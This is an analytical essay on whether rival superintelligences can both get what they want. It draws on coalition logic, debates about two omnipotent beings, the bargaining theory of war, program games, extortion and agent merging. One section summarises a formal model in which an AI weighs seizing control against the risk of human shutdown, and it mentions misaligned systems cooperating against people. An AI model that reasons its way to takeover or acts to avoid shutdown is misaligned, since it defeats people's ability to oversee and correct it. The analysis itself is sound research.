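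Logicians call a table like this a game form. *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (Kroupa and Teheux, 2014) explains that a game form describes the rules of a game without the players' preferences. A proof about what agents can force in a game form therefore holds whatever the agents want.

The model has a single round of simultaneous choices, but it can represent a struggle that lasts for centuries, because an "action" can be a complete plan that includes a reply to everything the agent might observe. Kroupa and Teheux show how this works when one player moves after seeing the other's move. The second player's options are then all the possible rules for choosing a reply, so the model still has a single round of simultaneous choices.

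### Why two rivals cannot both have this power

The proof depends on a principle known as superadditivity. If two coalitions have no member in common, and one can force φ while the other can force ψ, then together they can force both:

[C]φ and [D]ψ together imply [C ∪ D](φ and ψ), if C ∩ D = ∅

Coalition C has an action that guarantees φ whatever D and the other outsiders do. Likewise, coalition D has an action that guarantees ψ whatever C and the other outsiders do. If both coalitions take these actions, φ and ψ both hold. This reasoning fails for coalitions that share a member, because that member might have to do two things at the same time. For example, a machine with a single fleet may be able to reach either of two asteroids but not both.

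The power version of the argument now takes six steps:

1. Suppose the paperclip machine can force an outcome in P. It then has an action p that leads to P whatever the thumbtack machine does.
2. Suppose the thumbtack machine can also force an outcome in T. It then has an action t that leads to T whatever the paperclip machine does.
3. The machines are separate agents, so one can take action p while the other takes action t.
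4. Some outcome follows. By step 1 it belongs to P, and by step 2 it belongs to T.
5. But the goals are mutually exclusive, so no outcome belongs to both sets.
6. The suppositions in steps 1 and 2 therefore cannot both be true. At most one of the machines can force its goal.

Wang proves a general form of this result under the name "strategic exclusion". Let x be some feature of the world with a fixed list of possible values, such as who holds a resource, and let A and B be two non-overlapping sets of those values. If one coalition can force x to take a value in A, then no coalition made up entirely of other members can force x to take a value in B. Wang presents the theorem as a consequence of ordinary superadditivity. The new part is the setting, a version of coalition logic in which a variable always has exactly one value.

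Wang's variables have only finitely many possible values, but the six steps above also work with infinitely many. Kroupa and Teheux report that logicians had to repair one of Pauly's theorems for the infinite case. That theorem is about which patterns of power could arise from some game, and the argument here does not use it.

A similar limit applies to agents that can partly succeed. Kroupa and Teheux extend coalition logic to guarantees that come in degrees. A coalition's guarantee is the highest score it can secure with a single action, whatever its opponents do. Suppose two machines divide a fixed stock of steel and each machine's score is its share. If the paperclip machine can guarantee itself 60 percent, the thumbtack machine can guarantee itself at most 40 percent, because otherwise both could act on their guarantees and end up with more steel than there is. The guarantees can also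 add up to much less than the whole. In the asteroid example, neither machine can guarantee itself any metal.

Step 3 is the most questionable step. Even if the paperclip machine had secretly installed an off switch in the thumbtack machine, so that its rival could take action t only with permission, the two machines could not both be all-powerful. An action that the paperclip machine can prevent does not work "whatever the paperclip machine does", so the supposition in step 2 would already be false. Agents whose choices are tied together are a more serious exception. If two copies of one program always act alike, the combination of p and t may never occur, and the proof does not apply to them.

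Cooperation cannot change this result either, although it overcomes many other limits. In *A Logic of Inability* (2026), Wang describes agents who can reach a goal together but not separately. All the agents together can bring about any outcome that some combination of their actions would produce. The two machines could agree to give the asteroid to either of them, or to neither, but no combination of their actions would give the whole asteroid to each.

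### "At most one" does not mean "one"

When two rivals cannot both succeed, whether one of them must succeed depends on their goals. In *Some Omnipotent Beings* (1971), the philosopher Louis Werner distinguished contrary wills from contradictory ones. If one being wills that every physical object be red all over and another wills that every object be blue all over, their wills are contrary. They cannot both come true, but both can fail, for instance if everything is green. If one being wills that a stone continue to exist and the other wills that it cease to exist, their wills are contradictory, and one of them must come true.

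A machine that aims to turn the universe into paperclips and one that aims to turn it into thumbtacks have contrary goals, which means that they cannot both succeed but can both fail. Both fail if the universe remains mostly hydrogen, or if a war destroys them both. Two chess players who each want to win also have contrary goals, and both fail if the game is a draw.

A contest can be certain to have a winner even though neither side can guarantee its own win. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails at the same moment. One player wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Every round therefore has a winner, but Wang points out that neither player can force a win, because each possible choice loses to one of the opponent's choices. The first player can't force a match, but that doesn't mean the second can force a mismatch, since the second would have to know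 what the first was going to show.

Intelligence helps in this game only by helping a player predict the opponent. Against someone who chooses by tossing a fair coin, every strategy wins half the time, so a superintelligence does no better than a child.

Wang's *Beyond Ability* (2026) distinguishes two conditions that "cannot force it" can describe. A coalition that cannot force a result may still be able to force the opposite, as a committee member with a veto can stop a bill without being able to pass it. Wang calls a coalition "fully unable" only if it can force neither. In matching pennies, each player alone can force neither a match nor a mismatch, although the two together could produce either. In the asteroid example, the paperclip machine can prevent its rival from getting the metal, but it is fully unable to settle whether anyone gets the metal, because that depends on the thumbtack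 machine's choice whether or not the paperclip machine sends a fleet.

### When one side must be able to win

If one player of matching pennies has to show a coin first, the other can win every time. This is a simple case of Zermelo's theorem. One player in a two-player game has a winning strategy if the players take turns, both see every move, chance plays no part, the game ends after a limited number of moves, and it cannot end in a draw.

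The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logics for Analyzing Games* (2019) derives the shortest case from the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false. Suppose Adam makes one move, Eve makes one move, and the game ends. Either Eve has a winning reply to every move Adam could make, or she doesn't. If she does, those replies are her winning strategy. If she doesn't, Adam can make a move to which she has no winning reply, and he wins because there are no draws.

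In a longer game, we can work backwards from the end. Suppose the two machines take turns removing one or two ingots from a pile, and whichever takes the last ingot wins. A machine that faces one or two ingots can take what is left and win. A machine that faces three must leave one or two, so it loses. A machine that faces four or five can leave three and win. A machine that faces six must leave four or five, so whichever machine moves first in a six-ingot game loses to correct play, however intelligent it is.

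If the game allows draws, the same reasoning leaves three possibilities: one player can force a win, the other can, or each can force at least a draw. In noughts and crosses, each player can force at least a draw. The reasoning also applies to chess, under rules that prevent endless play, but it does not show which possibility holds.

A struggle between two superintelligences would probably meet few of the theorem's conditions. The machines could act at the same time and hide their weapons and plans. The struggle could end in ruin for both or in a permanent standoff, and it might have no last move from which to work backwards. Pauly's logic suits such cases better. *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* generalises Parikh's earlier logic of games and drops its assumption that one of two players must have a winning strategy. So if the paperclip machine cannot force a win, it does not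 follow that the thumbtack machine can.

### The debate on two omnipotent beings

Philosophers of religion have long asked a similar question about omnipotent beings, although a superintelligence is not omnipotent. According to Werner, the medieval philosophers Duns Scotus and William of Ockham both considered an argument that there could not be two omnipotent beings, because their wills might conflict.

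The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* gives a modern version of the argument, in which omnipotence means power that no being could exceed. One omnipotent agent tries to move a feather while another tries to keep it still. Intuitively, neither has any effect on the feather. But then the first agent lacks the power to move a feather and the second lacks the power to keep it still, so it would be absurd to call either omnipotent.

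The entry defines power as ability plus opportunity, so a being that circumstances can prevent from using its abilities is not omnipotent. The entry therefore rejects the possible reply that both agents still have the ability and lack only the opportunity.

Mele and Smith (1988), in *The New Paradox of the Stone*, argue that two omnipotent beings, whom they call Fred and Barney, could coexist. They start from Thomas Aquinas's principle that even an omnipotent being cannot do what is logically impossible. Fred cannot make a stone too heavy for Barney to lift, but this is no defect in Fred, because a stone too heavy for an omnipotent being to lift is a contradiction. Suppose Fred tries to move a stone while Barney tries to hold it still. It is impossible to move a stone that an omnipotent being wills to hold still, or to hold still a stone that an omnipotent being wills to move. Both fail,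 but they remain omnipotent because they fail only at impossible tasks.

The stone must still either move or stay in place. Mele and Smith suggest that, if the world allows events without causes, it may move without anything moving it or stay in place without anything holding it. They think the same explanation applies to contradictory aims, as when Fred wants to destroy a stone that Barney wants to preserve. Werner had held that two omnipotent beings could not have contradictory wills, since nothing could then happen. Mele and Smith reply that either result could happen, provided that neither being causes it.

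Mele and Smith acknowledge that, on this defence, two omnipotent beings in constant conflict over everything they tried to change would accomplish less than an ordinary person. They do not conclude that such beings are weak, and write that "their problem lies in their aspirations". Baillie and Hagen (2008), in *There cannot be two omnipotent beings*, find the position absurd because we would have to call an utterly powerless being omnipotent.

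Baillie and Hagen seem right about the ordinary meaning of "omnipotent". If a being's failures never count against its power when an equally powerful opponent caused them, power has little to do with getting results. But both sides of the dispute agree that neither being carries out its intention, and they disagree only about whether the two should still be called omnipotent.

Two such beings could also coexist if they never came into conflict. Swinburne (1988) argues in *Could There be More Than One God?* that perfectly good beings would recognise a duty not to frustrate each other's good works. Even if one god would not have chosen to create a particular universe, it would support that universe once another god had created it.

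Even so, Swinburne argues that two gods could conflict, because two acts may be equally good but incompatible. It might be just as good for the Earth to go round the Sun in one direction as in the other, and each god might choose a different direction. Swinburne compares them to two people who meet on a pavement and both step to the same side. Goodwill alone doesn't prevent such conflicts, and neither does voting, because two voters who disagree always tie. Swinburne's solution is for one god to divide responsibilities between them. That god has the authority to do so as the source of the other's existence.

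Baillie and Hagen reject the view that two omnipotent beings could exist if their wills could not conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on omnipotence objects that two perfect beings could still disagree about whether a feather moves, since either outcome may be morally permissible. It also considers whether something like quantum entanglement, which links the properties of distant particles, might keep the two wills in agreement. But entangled particles can be linked so that their properties are always opposite, and two omnipotent beings might likewise be linked so that they always disagreed.

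Swinburne's answer avoids a contest by changing what the rivals want and adding an agreed rule about who decides what, so it does not show how two opponents could both win. The paperclip and thumbtack machines have no shared morality to make them give way, and neither has authority over the other. They could still agree on a rule, but each would need a reason to accept it.

### Power depends on the opponent

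A superintelligence with no serious rival may get roughly whatever it wants, but two superintelligences with incompatible goals cannot both do so. It is consistent to suppose that each could force its goal if people were its only opponents, because each supposition leaves out the other machine. Once both machines are in the same world, at least one can no longer force its goal, and perhaps neither can.

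A coalition can force an outcome only if it has an action that achieves that outcome whatever outsiders do. A capable new rival outside the coalition adds to what outsiders could do, so its arrival can take away some of the coalition's guarantees but cannot add any, provided the rival also has the option of doing nothing.

A claim about a machine's power is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the opponents and the circumstances. With the same intelligence, the paperclip machine may be able to take the asteroid from people, or from a thumbtack machine whose fleet is a month away, but not from one whose fleet is ready to leave.

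Which rival succeeds can also depend on what happens if they block each other. In a variation on their story, Mele and Smith suppose that Fred knows in advance that the stone will move if he and Barney fight to a standstill. Fred can then get what he wants just by starting the fight, although he is no stronger than Barney. Likewise, if one machine wants to take the stars apart for metal and another wants them left as they are, the second may need only a stalemate to succeed.

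## Why rivals would bargain, and when bargaining fails

Suppose one machine wants to fill the universe with paperclips and another wants to fill it with staples. At most one of them can have everything, but it doesn't follow, as is often argued, that they must eventually fight to the death. A machine that can't be sure of winning has to compare a war with the best division it could get without one, and a war uses up resources that a division would leave intact.

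### The deals that both sides prefer to war

The political scientist Fearon (1995) asked in *Rationalist explanations for war* why rational states ever fight. Whatever the result of a war, both sides would have done better to agree on that result beforehand and avoid the losses from fighting. In his example, two people have $100 to divide. They can agree on a split or go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

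The same reasoning applies to the two machines. Suppose that the paperclip machine would win a war with probability p and that the winner takes everything. Both machines have linear goals, so each one's utility equals its share. War costs the paperclip machine a and the thumbtack machine b, on a scale where the whole universe is worth 1. War is then worth p − a to the paperclip machine and 1 − p − b to the thumbtack machine. If x is the paperclip machine's share in a peaceful division, both machines prefer peace whenever

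p − a < x < p + b

This is the bargaining range, and its width is a + b. Under these assumptions it always exists, provided that war costs something.

Suppose p is 0.6, a is 0.1 and b is 0.05. War is then worth 0.5 to the paperclip machine and 0.35 to the thumbtack machine, so both do better than war under any division that gives the paperclip machine between 50 and 65 percent.

The formula expresses each side's losses from war as a fraction of what is at stake. Two states that quarrel over a border town may lose far more in a war than the town is worth, so the range of deals both would prefer to war is wide. Two machines that contest the whole universe might consider the loss of a planet trivial. If each would lose only a thousandth of the universe's value, the range is 0.2 percentage points wide, and a small error by either side could put an offer outside it. A war that destroyed galaxies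 would make the range much wider.

### Machines that prefer to gamble

Fearon assumes that neither side prefers a gamble to a certain share of the same average size. His conclusion depends heavily on this assumption, as the shapes of utility discussed earlier show. The table holds the odds and the losses in utility fixed and changes only how the machines value their shares.

| Utility of share x | Least the paperclip machine accepts | Most the thumbtack machine concedes | Bargaining range |
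|---|---|---|---|
| √x (diminishing returns) | 25% | 88% | 25% to 88% |
| x (linear) | 50% | 65% | 50% to 65% |
| x² (increasing returns) | 71% | 41% | None |

With increasing returns, where the value of a share is its square, the machines need about 71 and 59 percent of the universe to get values of 0.5 and 0.35. Those shares add up to 130 percent, so no split can satisfy both. If the machines were equally likely to win a war, an equal split would satisfy both only if war reduced each one's expected payoff by at least a quarter of the value of total victory.

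Fearon doubts that many leaders have had such preferences. Like a compulsive gambler, such a leader would keep accepting bets until the state and the regime were gone. That is a good reason to expect few of them to last through a long series of wars, but it is less reassuring about a machine that would have to win only once.

### Choosing a point in the range

Every share between 50 and 65 percent beats war, but the machines disagree about which share to choose. If the paperclip machine can act first and leave its rival only the choice between giving way and fighting, it takes 65 percent. The mathematician John Nash proposed a more even-handed rule in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). It starts from what each side would get if the talks failed, and selects the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over that outcome. Here the product is

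(x − 0.5) × (0.65 − x)

It is largest at x = 0.575. The paperclip machine gets 57.5 percent and the thumbtack machine 42.5 percent, and each is 7.5 percentage points better off than in a war. Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions. No other split would make one side better off without making the other worse off, sides in identical positions are treated alike, the units used to measure utility don't matter, and removing options the sides would not have chosen doesn't change the result.

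The rule favours whichever side would lose less from a breakdown in bargaining. The paperclip machine's share is slightly below its 60 percent chance of victory because it would lose more from war than its rival would. Linear goals are also an advantage. If war would leave both sides with nothing, two linear machines would divide the universe equally, but a linear machine facing one with square-root utility would get two-thirds. The square-root machine gets so much of its utility from its first few percent of the universe that it would lose more from a breakdown.

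Rational rivals need not adopt Nash's rule. The paperclip machine might insist on 60 percent, to match its odds, while its rival insists that 57.5 percent is fair. If both have irrevocably committed to these figures, they will fight over 2.5 percentage points, even though both would prefer either figure to war. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists incompatible commitments and conflicting notions of fairness among the causes of conflict between capable agents. It treats good bargaining as a separate skill that doesn't automatically come with intelligence.

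### Hidden strength and bluffing

So far both machines have known the true value of p. Now suppose each believes it has a 60 percent chance of winning. The paperclip machine wants at least 50 percent and the thumbtack machine at least 55 percent, so no division satisfies both. In general, mutual optimism closes the bargaining range when the two estimates together exceed 100 percent by at least a + b.

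Fearon argues that optimism doesn't fully explain war between rational agents. Two such agents with the same information should arrive at the same estimate, so if their estimates differ, each must know something the other doesn't. Each should realise this and distrust its own estimate. They could agree on p and find a deal by sharing what they know. They may fail to do so because each wants a favourable deal as well as peace, and so has a reason to exaggerate its strength.

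The same trouble can arise when the machines agree about the odds of victory. Suppose that the thumbtack machine's losses from war would be either 0.05 or 0.25, with equal probability, and that only it knows which. The paperclip machine can take 65 percent without risking war. If it takes 85 percent, its rival gives way if the loss would be 0.25 and fights if it would be 0.05. This gamble is worth 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.675, which is more than 0.65, so a rational paperclip machine accepts an even chance of a war that both sides would rather avoid. Asking the thumbtack machine about its losses wouldn't help, because it would give the lower figure in either case. Fearon proves both results more generally. Under broad conditions, a state that is unsure of its opponent's resolve does best to run some risk of war, and statements that don't themselves change either side's payoff do not reduce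 that risk.

A signal can be informative if a weaker side would be unwilling to send it. Mobilising an army is one such signal, but it also brings war closer. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, since the Germans knew that Russia had a reason to bluff. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

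States also conceal their strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It might have won concessions by convincing the Russians of this, but they had no reason to believe a mere announcement, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

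### Promises that nobody can enforce

Even with no secrets, rivals may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, where both players already know everything relevant, so better communication wouldn't help them. In Fearon's example, two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. The threat of punishment in later dealings often keeps people cooperating, but a gunslinger who is killed can't punish his killer, so a long future together doesn't solve this problem.

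In Fearon's model, an advantage to whoever attacks first narrows the range of deals that both sides will keep. Suppose the paperclip machine's chance of winning is 65 percent if it attacks first and 55 percent if its rival does. It will keep a deal only if its share is worth at least as much as a surprise attack, so it needs at least 0.65 − 0.1, or 55 percent. The thumbtack machine's chance is 45 percent if it attacks first, so it needs at least 0.45 − 0.05, or 40 percent. The range has shrunk from 15 points to 5. If the paperclip machine's chances are 70 and 50 percent instead, the machines need 60 and 45 percent, and no division satisfies both. The range vanishes when the advantage of striking first, which is the difference between the paperclip machine's two chances, is larger than a + b.

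In that case, many deals would still be better for both sides than war, but each side would break any of them. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages have rarely been so large among states. The European powers of 1914 had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He finds it more plausible that such advantages make other problems worse, because a narrow range is easier to miss. An advantage to the defender widens the range.

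Shifts in power create another commitment problem. Suppose that the machines divide an income of 1 in every period and value each period's income at 90 percent of the previous one's, so all income from now on is worth 10. The thumbtack machine has a 60 percent chance of winning a war today, but only a 20 percent chance from the next period on. War costs it 0.5. If it fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.5 = 5.5. If it waits, the paperclip machine, by then stronger, will concede only enough to prevent a war. That concession will be worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.5 = 1.5 next period, or 1.35 at today's value. Even if the paperclip machine gives up all of this period's income, waiting is worth only 1 + 1.35 = 2.35 to the thumbtack machine, so it attacks now.

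A permanent division of 60 to 40 in the thumbtack machine's favour would be better for both, but the paperclip machine can't promise to respect it after growing stronger. Fearon notes that the declining side in this situation fights because of the peace terms it would have to accept later, and may have no fear of being attacked. He cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. One remedy is for the rising side to give away some of the sources of its new strength. Eighteenth- and nineteenth-century states did something similar when they compensated their rivals for territorial gains.

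### Prizes that cannot be shared

Some prizes seem impossible to divide. Fearon's example is which prince should sit on the throne of Spain. For the two machines, the position of singleton might be such a prize, if each wants supremacy everywhere. Fearon doubts that many disputes between states are truly indivisible, because the side that gives way can receive money or a concession on another matter, and two claimants can take turns. They can also draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did to allocate construction contracts.

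Rivals that can't divide a prize can still divide the chance of winning it by holding a lottery. If the paperclip machine gets everything with probability q and nothing otherwise, the lottery is worth q to it and 1 − q to its rival. With the original numbers, both prefer the lottery to war for any q between 50 and 65 percent. Setting q at 60 percent gives each side the same chance of winning as war would, without the destruction. The same range works for the machines with increasing returns, even though no division of the universe would satisfy both, because only the probability of getting everything matters to them in such a lottery.

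The political scientist Robert Powell replied in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that, because such lotteries exist, indivisible stakes are not a separate cause of war, and the obstacle is the inability to commit to the result. Both sides may prefer a lottery to war beforehand, but the loser can still fight afterwards. If the thumbtack machine loses the lottery and accepts the result, it gets nothing. If it fights, it can expect 0.35, as before. Likewise, a paperclip machine that loses can expect 0.5 from fighting. Each side foresees this, so neither relies on the lottery.

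Bargaining is hardest when the loser must accept its own removal. A state that loses a province still has other provinces to protect, and it may hope for better terms next time. A machine facing removal has no such reason for restraint. War damage matters to it only if it wins, because otherwise it will own nothing that the war could damage. A paperclip machine in this position would therefore fight even with a tiny chance of victory, unless its rival offered to make some paperclips after the paperclip machine was gone. The offer would have to be irrevocable, because nobody would be left to object if the rival withdrew it.

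A lottery over survival could work only if losing the draw also took away the ability to fight. The machines might place all their weapons and factories under a mechanism that neither controls, which would hold the draw and hand everything to the winner. They would have to do this at the same time and be sure that the mechanism was fair and that neither had a hidden reserve. If they could do all this, they could usually agree on a peaceful division too, so the lottery would be useful mainly to machines with increasing returns or with a goal that allows no sharing.

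### What greater intelligence would change

Superintelligent rivals would probably avoid many of the miscalculations that make human wars hard to explain as rational choices, because they could simulate a war in detail and, given the same data, should agree closely about who would win. But they would still have reasons to keep data secret, which can make bargaining fail. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that such failures come from strategic incentives, so general advances in AI may not solve them by default. It cites Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem that a buyer and a seller who each privately know what a good is worth to them cannot always be sure of making a trade that would benefit both.

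A more fundamental change would be the ability to read another agent's program. According to *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021), the idea of making one's choice depend on an opponent's goes back at least to Thomas Schelling in 1956, and Tennenholtz introduced the version for computer programs in 2004. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each machine loses 25 points in a war. Suppose each machine now hands its decision to a program that can read the other's program. One such program holds back if the other program is identical to it and attacks otherwise. If both machines submit this program, there is peace, even though neither could trust the other's promises. A machine that submits any other program is attacked, so it loses at least 25 points and gains nothing.

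*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) proves theorems about programs that read one another and finds that even a single game between two fully specified programs can have a counterintuitive outcome. In practice, a machine also has to show that the code it discloses is the code that will control its weapons, and that no undisclosed copy exists elsewhere.

Disclosure can itself be dangerous. *Conditional Recall* (2025) explains that a party that reveals private information in a negotiation can't be sure the other will use it only for that negotiation. A buyer who has inspected a secret no longer needs to pay for it. A machine that opened its code to a rival might reveal how to break into it, just as disclosure would have revealed Japan's war plans in 1904.

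Readable programs might also reduce the damage when negotiations fail. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) examines this possibility. A safe Pareto improvement changes how agents play so that all of them do better than they would have by default, however the default would have turned out. For example, if two machines made incompatible demands, their programs might simulate a war and divide the universe according to the result. Each machine would face the same odds as in a real war but lose nothing to the fighting. Like the lottery, this works only if the loser of the simulation cannot start a real war.

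Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* predicts that superintelligence will make iron-clad contracts possible, which would remove the problem of mutual distrust. If so, most of the failures above would disappear once the contracts were in force. But the rivals must first survive long enough to develop them, and the progress that makes the contracts possible could also make that period more dangerous. A lead in AI research might turn into a military lead within months, and such abrupt shifts make preventive war attractive. Fast weapons may give an advantage to whoever strikes first. A machine might also develop a decisive capability in secret, whereas an army on the move is hard to hide. Whether the early dangers outweigh the later benefits depends largely on which technology comes first, and bargaining theory can't predict that.

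### Extortion and executed threats

Better ways to commit make threats more credible, as well as promises. Suppose the machines have divided the universe peacefully. The paperclip machine then threatens to burn 10 percent of the universe, all from the thumbtack machine's share, unless the thumbtack machine hands over 5 percent. The paperclip machine would lose 1 percent by carrying out the threat. If the thumbtack machine refuses, burning the matter gains the paperclip machine nothing, so the threat isn't credible without commitment. But if the paperclip machine has irreversibly bound itself to carry out the threat, the thumbtack machine does better to hand over 5 percent than to lose 10.

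The thumbtack machine could commit to never giving in to threats. A rival that knew this in advance would have no reason to threaten it. But if the rival had already committed to carrying out its threat, or didn't believe the refusal, it would carry out the threat and both would lose. Each machine therefore has a reason to commit first, and if they commit at about the same time, the result may be the worst for both.

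Forethought distinguishes extortion from trade by its effect on the victim. Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably regard the world as worse than if Alice had never existed. In an ordinary trade, both parties think the trade improves matters. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats themselves, so they could lose much of what they own to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat.

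Some agents have more to fear from threats than others. The worst a rival can do to the paperclip machine is leave it with no paperclips, but an agent that cares about suffering can face outcomes far worse than an empty universe. On moral views that give more weight to bad things than to good ones, a small fraction of resources used to carry out threats could cancel most of the value of the future. Forethought is unsure whether rivals would all agree to a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, since some might expect to gain from making them.

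Baumann proposed surrogate goals in 2017 as a way to make executed threats harmless. The owner of an AI agent gives it an extra goal, such as preventing some otherwise unimportant event, and makes it care about that goal as much as about what a threatener would normally attack. The threatener can then get the same concessions by threatening to cause the unimportant event. If the agent refuses and the threatener goes ahead, nothing of real value is lost. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tries to make agents built on language models respond to threats against the surrogate goal as they would to ordinary threats.

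A surrogate goal doesn't make the threatener worse off, as a policy of never giving in would, so the threatener has no reason to resist it. The agent also doesn't need to work out who has the stronger bargaining position. But the threatener has to believe that the agent really cares about the surrogate, and a threatener that ignores the surrogate will go on threatening the original target. Surrogate goals also do nothing to prevent extortion, since the agent gives up as much as it would have without one.

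### A formal model of confrontation

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, studies a conflict between one AI system and the people who can switch it off. The system gets a reward of 1 in each period in which it runs, and values a reward one period later at γ times its present value, where γ is less than 1. People shut it down in any period with probability h. The system can instead seize control at once, for a single payment of C, after which nobody can shut it down. The two options are worth

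cooperation: 1 / (1 − γ(1 − h))

takeover: γ / (1 − γ) − C

With γ at 0.99 and h at 1 percent, cooperation is worth about 50.25 and takeover 99 − C. The system therefore seizes control if C is below 48.75, or nearly 49 periods' worth of reward. If the system is less patient, with γ at 0.9, and faces a 10 percent chance of shutdown, the threshold falls to about 3.74.

Saklakov then lets people in the model respond. If the system would lose nothing by seizing control, people who know this have a reason to shut it down first, and the model has no stable peace. Peace can last if a takeover would leave the system worse off. If a takeover would leave it exactly as well off, the system has nothing to gain by seizing control, so peace would still be an equilibrium in the usual sense, though a fragile one.

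The result depends heavily on the assumption that every takeover succeeds. If only half of the attempts succeeded and the rest ended in shutdown, takeover would be worth at most 49.5 in the first example, and the system would cooperate even if the attempt itself didn't reduce its payoff. The model also excludes bargaining by holding h fixed. If people could bind themselves never to shut the system down, cooperation would be worth 100 and takeover at most 99. If attempting takeover reduced the system's payoff by 1, lowering the risk of shutdown to about one in 5,000 per period would be enough for it to cooperate. The conflict is thus a commitment problem of the kind Fearon describes. People may still have good reasons to keep the off switch, particularly if they don't know what the system would do without it.

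Saklakov conjectures that in a group of several AI systems, even one with nothing to lose by seizing power could destabilise the whole group. The first attack might force the others to react and draw everyone into the conflict. Saklakov also says that two misaligned systems might cooperate against people, or that one might attack people early to gain an advantage over the other, but leaves the analysis of such cases to future work. The model therefore does not prove that rival superintelligences must fight.

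### Deals before anyone knows who will lead

If power is about to shift, rivals may do best to make a deal before either knows whom the shift will favour. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) compares such deals to insurance, which a homeowner can buy only before lightning strikes. In its main example, the United States and China expect that one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete domination. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both countries value resources logarithmically, so each tenfold increase is worth as much to them as the last.

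At even odds, each country values the gamble the same as a certain 100 units, while an equal division would give each 5,000. Each would therefore prefer any deal that gives it more than 100 units, which leaves 9,800 units to divide between them. This surplus shrinks as one country becomes more likely to win.

| Favourite's chance of domination | Surplus from a deal, as a share of all resources |
|---|---|
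| 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 95% | 37% |
| 99% | 9% |

Both rivals would accept an equal split as long as each has at least about an 8 percent chance of winning. If one rival's chance is lower than that, some deal is still possible, but the split becomes more unequal as the chance falls.

Forethought also shows that the expected surplus falls over time even when the odds are already uneven. Today's best estimate of the odds is also the best estimate of tomorrow's, so news is as likely, on average, to bring the odds closer together as to move them further apart. But the surplus shrinks more when the odds move apart than it grows when they move together by the same amount. If the favourite is still tempted to wait for a stronger position, the weaker side can offer it a larger share now, taken from the surplus that delay would destroy.

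The size of these gains depends on diminishing returns. For two linear machines, the same gamble is worth about 10,000p to one and 10,000(1 − p) to the other. These always add up to the entire stock, so uncertainty creates no surplus to share. By bargaining, the paperclip and thumbtack machines would gain only the resources that a fight would have used up or destroyed. They may still have reason to deal early, because doing so can keep the declining side from attacking and can set up enforcement while each side is still strong enough to insist on it.

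Such bargains are hard to enforce, because a country confident of domination no longer needs to fear sanctions or a bad reputation. One of Forethought's proposals is for the two sides to grow in step, so that neither can ever win by cheating once and each can retaliate against small violations. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a precedent from arms control. It limited defences against nuclear weapons, which kept both superpowers vulnerable and made cheating less attractive. Growing in step fails if one side can develop the decisive technology in secret.

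Each side could also give an AI system the power to punish violations by either side, or the two could jointly build an AI-controlled force to police the agreement. A more modest deal might cover only the next 20 years. But as the deal neared its end, both sides would have a reason to race for a stronger position in the next round of talks. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, though more hopeful than not.

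Early deals also commit people before they understand what they are giving up. In the 1990s, Russia gave all its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most people knew little about such assets and sold them almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. Forethought suggests caps on how much of the future anyone can sign away, and procedures for cancelling deals that were clearly unwise when the parties made them. But a deal that one side can easily escape gives the other less security.

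Readers raised further objections to a summary of the proposal, finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026). Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested that the parties agree only on general principles and leave wiser successors to work out the terms. Michael Dickens argued that two powers capable of such cooperation should first agree not to build superintelligence until they know how to make it safe. OscarD worried that two separate powers would keep threatening each other as they spread through space, and preferred a single superintelligence that gave weight to the values of both. This would avoid having to enforce a treaty between two superintelligences, but the two countries would have to trust each other while they built the shared one.

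## Merging rival goals into one agent

Under a treaty, the paperclip machine and the thumbtack machine both survive, and each has to keep watching the other. They could instead build a third machine that pursues a compromise between their goals, give it everything they own, and shut themselves down. Companies merge too, but a merger might suit machines better, because whoever builds a machine may be able to specify its goals exactly.

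### Trading and merging

In *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) began with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce their contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but face higher agency costs, the losses that arise because the people running an organisation have their own aims. A merged company has to supervise its managers and staff for as long as it exists.

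Machines that trade would have the same costs as companies that trade. Unlike a merged company, a merged machine would have no staff with other aims. The two original machines would each only need to check, while building it, that it would pursue the agreed goal. Dai thought this was much easier than proving what program an existing machine is running, and suggested that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton.

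This comparison assumes the successor stays a single agent. A machine that filled many galaxies would probably need copies of itself millions of light years apart. If their goals drifted apart, agency costs would return.

Dai also considered minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves. They could each adopt the same combined goal, and a trusted third party could check that they had all done so. But this process might stop before it produced a singleton, because once only two groups remained, there would be no third party to check them.

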